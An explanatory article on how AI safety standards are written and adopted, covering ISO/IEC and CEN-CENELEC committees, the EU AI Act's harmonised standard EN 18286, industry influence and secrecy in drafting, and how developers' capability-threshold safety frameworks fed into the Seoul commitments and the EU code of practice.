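# Standard-setting by AI developers and their internal safety practice

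## What AI safety standards are and what it means to follow one

An AI safety standard is a published set of agreed requirements for how an organisation should build, test or manage AI systems, or for how well those systems must perform, to limit the harm they cause. Committees of experts write most standards, and many of those experts work for the companies, including AI developers, that will later apply them. AI developers also run their own safety programmes under policies they write themselves. Someone who reads that a company follows a standard therefore needs to know what the standard requires and who, if anyone, has checked that the company meets those requirements.

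There is no agreed definition of a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national organisations, use a narrow one. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) quotes it: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here does not require unanimity. Some scholars prefer a wider definition that includes rules from business groups and open-source communities. The difference matters for AI because much of the guidance on the most advanced models comes from outside the formal standards system. A standards body is an organisation, such as ISO or IEC, that drafts and publishes agreed technical or management requirements. An industry consortium is a group of companies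 that writes specifications or guidance outside those bodies.

### Laws, codes, commitments and company policies

Several other kinds of document also set out what AI developers should do, and news reports often confuse them. The table adapts a typology from Schiff's *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (2026), which cautions that the categories overlap.

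| Instrument | Who writes it | What holds a company to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Fines and other penalties | The EU's AI Act |
| Standard | A standards body | Nothing by itself; a buyer, a contract or a law can add pressure | ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management |
| Code of practice | Experts whom a public authority convenes, with industry and others contributing | Signature, and the regulator's attention afterwards | The EU code for general-purpose AI |
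| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with governments | Reputation | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer's own management | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |

Unlike a law, a standard binds nobody until someone adopts it. The code of practice in the table is the EU's voluntary code of July 2025, which providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into products) can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A voluntary commitment is usually a short public promise that is much less detailed than a standard and that no auditor checks.

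A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The developer can rewrite it without outside approval. A document's name doesn't reliably show what type it is. Schiff's typology, for example, classifies Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as an internal company policy. A code can also set requirements for a developer's framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the EU code, a provider has to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk, and describe that allocation in its framework.

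### The organisations that write them

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes the international standards on AI. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers, with one vote per country. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

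CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which adopts international standards that suit European needs and drafts new ones where none do. Its main task is to support EU legislation. As of July 2026, it had published 18 standards and had 35 in preparation.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide to internal governance that draws heavily on ISO's work on risk. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and works with developers under voluntary agreements. The department formed CAISI in 2025 from the former US AI Safety Institute.

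The Frontier Model Forum is an industry consortium that publishes technical reports and guidance on the safety of the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often work like formal standards in practice. Consortia can also move faster than ISO, which takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard.

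Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded another consortium, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), in 2021. It writes a technical specification for attaching a signed record of origin and editing to image, video and audio files. Google and OpenAI joined in 2024.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes several ways voluntary standards can acquire legal weight. A court deciding who is liable for harm may use a standard to judge whether someone behaved reasonably. A government may buy only from firms that meet a standard. A legislature may also write a standard's requirements into law, as the United States did for child car seats, which makes the standard almost the same as regulation.

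The EU has chosen a middle course. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal request that names the legal requirements to cover. JTC 21 drafts the text. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission assesses it against the AI Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard then becomes a harmonised standard, with an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the law.

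Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then prove that it meets the requirements. If it follows the standard, the public authority has to prove that it doesn't. Companies therefore have a reason to care about the standard's wording, even though following it is voluntary.

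The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, so following a standard on record-keeping creates no presumption about cybersecurity requirements. Authorities can also rebut it. The same presumption applies to "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, although the Commission's FAQ describes it as exclusive to harmonised standards.

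So far this process has produced little for AI. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and in July 2026 those on risk management, datasets and cybersecurity were still drafts. The first to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the standard gives providers of high-risk AI systems a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

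According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators postponed them partly because the standards were late. A company can thus already follow a harmonised standard before the duty it covers applies. Article 40 also allows developers of general-purpose models to use harmonised standards, but the standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems. Developers of the largest models have the code of practice instead, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

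### Managing a process and reaching a result

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must run its processes, for example by requiring it to keep a documented risk process, but does not fix how safe its product must be. A performance standard sets a measurable result that a product or system must reach, such as failing fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

EN 18286 is of the first kind. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how an organisation that provides AI systems should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is also of this kind, though the Commission considers its goals too different from the Act's for it to replace EN 18286. An auditor checks compliance with standards like these by looking at records and interviewing staff.

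Testers check whether a system meets a performance standard by counting its failures over many trials. Suppose each trial independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 2,995. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and more if even one fails. Before testing starts, the standard's drafters must agree on what a trial is, what counts as a failure and how closely the trials should resemble real use. Mature industries settle such details. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the US standard for child car seats runs to over 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers wash the dummies' clothes.

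AI has few standards that set precise performance thresholds, partly because experts do not yet agree on how to measure properties such as robustness and bias. Schiff classes NIST's framework as process-based, and finds that ISO/IEC reports on robustness and bias move towards performance requirements but often stop short of precise thresholds. There is also a trade-off between the two approaches. Process requirements are easier to verify but can become box-ticking, while performance targets leave engineers free to find their own solution but tempt them to optimise for the test.

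Sebastian Hallensleben, as chair of JTC 21, conceded that standards' usual focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Euronews (2025) reported his example: an AI system may carry the CE conformity mark, which companies obtain by following the processes in harmonised standards, and still be biased or discriminatory. The Commission's FAQ, by contrast, claims that developers who adopt harmonised standards ensure that their products meet "the highest safety standards", which is too strong a claim for a management-system standard. A well-run process makes a company more likely to notice a hazard, but how much more likely is an empirical question.

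### From drafting to safety

Four things are easy to confuse when a company speaks of its work on standards:

- Taking part in drafting means that the company's staff or paid experts help write the text.
- Formal adoption means that the company declares the standard to be its policy, by a board decision, a public statement or a signature.
- Adherence means doing in practice what the standard requires.
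- Being safe means that the company's systems do not in fact cause the harm that the standard exists to prevent.

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes standards that solve a coordination problem from those that restrain a harm to others. Nobody has to enforce the Wi-Fi standard, because a manufacturer that departs from it makes products that won't connect to other devices. But a factory that ignores a pollution limit saves money while harming its neighbours. Most AI safety standards resemble the pollution case. A developer that skips a risk review releases its model sooner, and may lose nothing unless a regulator, a customer or the public penalises it. C2PA's specification is partly of each kind, since a signed record is useful only if other companies' software can read it.

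A hypothetical developer, Brindle, sells a chat assistant and pays two engineers to sit on a national standards committee. One of them drafts a clause that requires a risk review before every release, and the committee approves it. Brindle's product team has never heard of the clause and releases updates as before, so the company's part in drafting the standard has not made its assistant any safer.

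A year later the board adopts the standard, announces this on the company's website and appoints a risk officer. That spring a competitor launches early. Brindle's product team rushes out an update and completes the review form the week after its release. The company has adopted the standard, in that the policy exists and someone is in charge of it, but its practice no longer matches the policy. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling.

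Under a stricter manager, Brindle then meets every clause of the standard, and each release is reviewed and signed off on time. But the review covers only the hazards that staff thought of, and they test for these only in English. Users discover that when they ask the same dangerous questions in another language, the assistant answers one in twenty in full. Brindle's product is unsafe even though the company follows the standard. The term decoupling also covers this gap between a practice and the result it is meant to produce. A performance standard would have narrowed the gap only if its trials had included the other language.

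Not every company goes through the four in order. A small firm can adhere to a standard it did not help write, and a cautious firm can build a safe system without adopting any standard.

Some of these four things are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Formal adoption is the easiest because companies advertise it, although Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of who has adopted which standard. It may be harder to find out what an adopted standard requires, since the finished documents are often paywalled and can cost hundreds of pounds.

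Participation in standard-setting is only partly public. Consortia generally publish their members' names, and companies sometimes announce their committee work, but many standards bodies have no public record of who proposed or drafted a text. In Europe, all ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Ombudsman reports that the Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants among the participants, and cited data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding the minutes. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but, the Ombudsman notes, has not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since asked the Commission for more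 openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Most of the work of following a standard takes place in internal records and meetings that the public cannot see. People outside the company therefore usually rely on certification, a written finding by an independent auditor that a defined part of an organisation meets a standard. Some firms certify themselves, so the public has only the company's word and the possibility that a regulator will check later. Some requirements can be checked in the product itself, such as a signed record in an image file, which anyone with the right software can inspect.

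Safety is the hardest of the four to observe. Outsiders can test a released model and collect incident reports, so they can sometimes show that a system is unsafe. A clean record is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, because it may only mean that nobody has yet found the combination of question and language that makes the system fail.

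## How AI developers take part in writing standards

AI developers help write European standards mainly by sending staff to national standards bodies, which appoint the experts who sit on the European committee, JTC 21. How much a company can change a standard and how much it costs to take part vary by stage. EN 18286, the quality-management standard for high-risk AI, is a useful example because it was the first AI Act standard to go from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal.

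### From request to citation

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request in May 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and issued an amended version in 2025. At this stage, the Commission decides which legal requirements the standards must cover. Before it sends a request, it consults four organisations that receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Officials call them the Annex III organisations, after the annex to the EU's standardisation regulation that sets the criteria they must meet.

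National bodies then nominate experts. Much of the public evidence about this stage comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. A company joins a national body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, pays a membership fee and asks for a place in the national delegation. A multinational can afford the fee and can join the national body in each country where it has an office. Interviewees also said that large firms pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the firms have no office.

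The experts write the text in working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. An editor maintains the draft, and a convenor decides when the group has reached consensus. The main burden is time, often years of it, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there keep track of the work and that at most five write. Companies with an internal policy on the subject have an advantage. Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so those who already have a policy can determine how the standard is framed.

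Working Group 2, whose convenor comes from the small-business organisation, drafted EN 18286. It first had to decide how much to take from the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, US interests and large technology companies pushed hard to use the international standard. The same Microsoft employee edited both that standard and the European project. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The group eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from the international standard where it had to. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and the Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the purpose.

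The seven Commission officials who observe JTC 21 have no vote, but they have some indirect influence over a text because they can warn the experts that the Commission is likely to reject it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. This is the cheapest way to take part because it requires no committee seat or travel, but commenters must know the draft is out and be able to read a technical document. The committee's experts then work through the comments and decide what to change. A company with staff on the committee can argue for its own comments at this point, while an outsider depends on someone else to take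 up theirs. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company.

The national bodies vote on the final text. Each has a "mirror committee" of its members that decides the country's position. The Annex III organisations can argue in the working groups but have no vote. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position agreed at home. But one JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that how a delegate speaks also matters, because it is possible to abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

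By 2025 the AI Act standards were well behind schedule. The ETUC newsletter reported that the Technical Board overseeing the work of CEN and CENELEC took two decisions that autumn to support JTC 21. Exceptional measures of October 2025 let small groups of experts finish late drafts, and let CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without a formal vote. The measures save months, but fewer people write the standards. If a draft skips the formal vote, the enquiry is the last stage at which national bodies and outside critics can object before publication.

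The Commission then assesses the published standard. It can refuse to cite the text but cannot rewrite it. For earlier standards, it hired the consultancy EY to advise on the assessment. EY also has people on JTC 21, and the Commission has kept the assessment of the AI standards in-house. Its staff use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the provider's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits the last criterion poorly, since a quality management system is by nature a set of duties for an organisation. But Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have such a system, so a standard on the subject could hardly avoid setting duties of this kind.

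The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliament and member states can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw it.

EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation, which is fast for a European standard. The average is around six years, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would cut this to about four, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). EN 18286 was still late for the AI Act, since the Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. Several others were still drafts in July 2026.

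### Who sits on JTC 21

Two public accounts of the committee's membership seem to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory found that most members came from companies and consultancies, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles, added others named in colleagues' posts, and checked sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The group acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every claim of membership. The Commission had told it that more than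 200 experts were involved.

The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness task group, chaired by a trade-union representative, launched in March 2025. Experts answered questions on matters such as their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The results are on an online platform that requires a login. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gave neither the number of respondents nor the share of each group, and said it held no official statistics of its own. About a year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

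Much of the difference could come from how each count treats consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory's list leaves 29 people outside the four groups above. If all 29 worked for public authorities or for themselves, the groups that the Commission counted together would total 65 of the 143 people, or 45 per cent. If the 24 consultants had also described themselves as independents, the total would be 89, or 62 per cent. So the same committee could have an industry majority under one count and a minority under the other. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because the questionnaire's categories and totals are not public.

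Each method is also likely to be biased. Consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. A questionnaire counts only the people who answer it, and one about inclusiveness may appeal most to people who care about the subject. The two counts were also made at different times.

Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of influence, since few members do the writing and national bodies cast the votes. One anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then finding out that they all had the same line manager. The national committees that publish their members lean towards industry. In France, companies hold more than half the seats, academics and researchers 18 per cent and civil society 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members come from industry. The British committee, which still takes part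 in European standardisation, has 89 members, of whom over half represent industry and two represent civil society.

The table shows which standards groups the leading AI developers and some other large technology companies are publicly known to take part in. The information on committee seats comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's research in late 2024.

| Company | JTC 21 | National AI committees | Frontier Model Forum |
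|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 employees, 1 recent employee | France, UK; heads Ireland's delegation | Founder |
| IBM | 4 employees, 6 former employees | France, UK | Not a member |
| Huawei | 4 employees, 2 recent employees | France, UK | Not a member |
| Amazon | 2 employees | France, UK | Member |
| Google | At least 1 employee, 2 recent employees | UK | Founder |
| Meta | None named | UK | Member |
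| OpenAI | None named | None named | Founder |
| Anthropic | None named | None named | Founder |

OpenAI and Anthropic may have experts whom the search missed, or may have sent some since. But their absence would not be surprising, because JTC 21's standards for high-risk uses matter most to firms that sell business software. Companies whose main product is a general-purpose model had more at stake in the EU code of practice, and contributed to it in workshops with the independent experts who chaired the drafting.

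Companies are also prominent internationally, in the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it at the time of the investigation, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working groups. These posts matter in Europe because JTC 21 reuses international texts. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was preparing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the ISO/IEC standards. Six of the editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

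### What outsiders cannot see

JTC 21's document platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Speakers at meetings give only their name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. CEN and CENELEC also bar members from sharing working documents outside the process.

Their code of conduct restricts what participants can say about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a flat ban on revealing anyone's identity or affiliation. The rule the Commission quotes is narrower. It applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Participants seem to read it broadly. One member from a non-profit organisation said the rules were so broad that it was impossible even to discuss who was on the committee.

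Outsiders cannot compare the positions a company takes during drafting with what it does afterwards. Suppose a developer argues in a working group for a weaker testing clause and then announces that it follows the finished standard. A customer can buy the standard and read the clause, but cannot find out that the developer asked for it or what the earlier draft required. Likewise, a developer that argued for a stricter clause and lost gets no public credit.

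Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, so the complaint was about the Commission's failure to make them more open. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She noted in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had denied responsibility for the process and its outcomes, which was hard to reconcile with recent case law. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

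The Commission answered in February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process closely but said that the standards bodies are responsible for the drafting. It also said that it had no record of the experts' employers. It argued that the Court of Justice's ruling on access to finished harmonised standards does not cover the committee's drafts, agendas or minutes, because a draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

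Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but publishing a list of members and their employers would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how the proposal to publish would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

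On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman welcomed the reply but found that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness. Most recently, on 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to act on the transparency of the bodies that develop the standards. Her requests do not bind the Commission. The standardisation regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 also aims to increase transparency and would make certain standards free to read, but Parliament and the Council have yet to consider it.

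### Why companies take part

The most obvious reason for companies to help write harmonised standards is legal certainty. Companies are the main users of these standards, as the Commission pointed out to the Ombudsman, and a company that follows one knows its legal position. Helping to write the standard also lets a company learn early what the law will require.

People who have sat on the committees describe other motives. According to Shrishak, the closer a standard is to a company's internal policy, the easier it is for that company to comply. Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of JTC 21, said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, which would spare them a separate set of rules for Europe. He added that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. An expert who worked on both committees attributed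 this preference to cost, and said that lobbying by technology companies often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, which nobody has to follow. A harmonised standard needs requirements, because only requirements can give a presumption of conformity. Some interviewees also suspected large companies of delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level.

This evidence is limited because several of the people quoted work for organisations that want stricter rules, others are anonymous, and none speaks for a large AI developer. Their accounts are more reliable on what companies argued for in meetings than on why. The accusation of deliberate delay has the weakest support, because sincere disagreement would also be likely to produce a long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001.

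The argument for involving industry in writing standards is that turning a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test takes people who have built and tested AI systems, and most of them work for companies. A standard written without them might be impossible to apply. Even Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights, sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards, because a law containing them all would be even more complex.

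The case against is that many of the questions are not technical. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a system to be "acceptable", and engineers have no special authority to say how much discrimination in recruitment is acceptable. Defining a term can involve the same kind of judgement, as a dispute over the word "risk" shows. In ISO/IEC standards, risk means risk to an organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert who sat on both committees said the ISO/IEC definition could have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The expert also said nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21, where there was a law to compare it with.

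Limited funding makes it harder for critics of industry to raise such points. The EU gives the consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental one €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while the small-business organisation has received €1.65 million in project grants. These figures cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission considers this enough to cover most of their costs. But Giorgi said that just collecting feedback and attending the meetings was a full-time job, and a non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents. Following the international committee as well would double the work, and the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend its meetings.

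Large companies do not always get the standard they want. During the work on EN 18286, they failed to get a finished international standard adopted in place of a European one, even though they had the most experienced experts and a Microsoft employee was the editor. The wording of the Act supported the smaller groups in the working group, and the Commission officials who would have to approve the result were watching. Critics are in a weaker position when the law is vaguer or when no regulator will review the text, as with most international standards.

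## How company safety practice becomes the text of rules

Developers published rules on the most severe risks of AI before governments or standards bodies did. The idea from those rules that has spread most widely is the capability threshold. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer promises to strengthen its safeguards before proceeding.

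### The first thresholds

Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. It followed a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The basic idea therefore came from outside the companies, though Anthropic worked out the details.

Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably stop criminals from stealing it. Anthropic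 could release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

Anthropic also had to test often enough to catch a model before it became dangerous. It promised a round of tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests in one round would have four times the effective compute by the next, and would trigger them while still a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the danger point. Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready by then, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

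OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which scored each type of risk after taking the company's safeguards into account, so better safeguards could lower a model's score. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic's levels instead described what a model could do without its safeguards, because someone who stole the model could remove its safety training for less than 1 per cent of what the model cost to train.

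In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it would like all frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to adopt such policies. Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024.

### From Seoul to Brussels

That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. A company could define its thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, but it had to explain how it chose them.

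In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief on what a framework should contain. Its members based it on the Seoul text, their own frameworks and expert advice. In February 2025 the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explained why most companies had chosen capability thresholds. A limit on computing power is easy to measure but misses small, dangerous models. A limit on risk itself would be best in principle, but AI developers lack the accident data and well-understood failures that let aviation regulators set acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since developers can test for capabilities, which indicate danger better than computing power does.

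Members also began to agree on where particular thresholds should lie. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology. A month later, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm when released without extra safeguards. Developers then use the second to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or train it further.

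The EU code of practice followed in July 2025. The table compares the wording at each step.

| Date | Text | What triggers action | What happens if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | The model nears the next safety level | Anthropic will pause training or delay deployment |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | The risk score after safeguards | No deployment above "medium", no further development above "high" |
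| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, from the UK government | Risk reaches a threshold the company has set | "In the extreme", the company will not develop or deploy the model at all |
| November 2024 | Frontier Model Forum brief | The model passes a capability or risk threshold | "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" |
| June 2025 | Frontier Model Forum report | Two thresholds in sequence | The developer "may" pause deployment or further development |
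| July 2025 | EU code, Commitment 4, on artificialintelligenceact.eu | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk | The company decides "whether or not to proceed" |

All six texts keep the basic structure, in which a test result determines what the company must do next, and leave the company to set the threshold. The scale of harm also stayed much the same. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed events that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

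The promise to stop weakened as it moved from company policy into shared commitments and rules. Anthropic had tied a pause to a specific list of missing safeguards. At Seoul the companies still committed outright not to develop or deploy, but only in extreme cases, and the Forum's brief listed a restriction as one example of appropriate action. The decline wasn't steady. A table in the same brief still lists a commitment to pause, and the code's detailed measures allow a company to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. That condition is firm, but the company itself judges whether it has met it, using criteria it wrote.

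Governments added most of what was new. Under the Seoul text, companies should take input from their home governments where appropriate and tell the public how they carry out their commitments. Under the code, a company must submit its framework to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. The code also covers harmful manipulation, which the Forum's consensus left out. OpenAI had tracked persuasion, a related risk, as a category in 2023 but dropped it in April 2025, three months before the code appeared.

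### Who shaped the code and who signed it

The European Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, and Marta Ziosi, co-author of *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

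Developers still had influence. Their frameworks gave the drafters a model, and the companies could comment on drafts and attend workshops. In the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters explain that they refined its commitments and measures after reviewing stakeholders' feedback on the second draft. Because the drafts are public, unlike JTC 21's working documents, outsiders can see what changed between them, but the drafts don't show who asked for a change. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's reliance on codes and standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, because it gives providers so much discretion and industry so much say in standard-setting.

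In April 2025, Lily Stelling and other researchers compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen developers. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters mostly wrote down what several leading firms already claimed to do, though it doesn't show that the firms did it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

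By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, refused to sign any of the code because it considered the text legally uncertain and broader than the AI Act. The split shows that developers did not get everything they wanted, and that a company can avoid parts of a voluntary code by not signing them, although it still has to comply with the Act.

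Companies now borrow wording from the rules they helped to inspire. METR (2025) offers developers a safety framework template, drawn first from the EU code and then from the common elements of existing company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, draws on METR's original proposal, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. If a new company framework closely matches the EU code, this may therefore mean only that both draw on the same sources.

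### What an adherence rate can hide

Suppose five firms have practice levels of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, where a higher number means safer practice. If drafters set a standard at 7, two firms meet it. If they set it at 5, four do. The adherence rate is 80 per cent instead of 40, but no firm has changed its practice.

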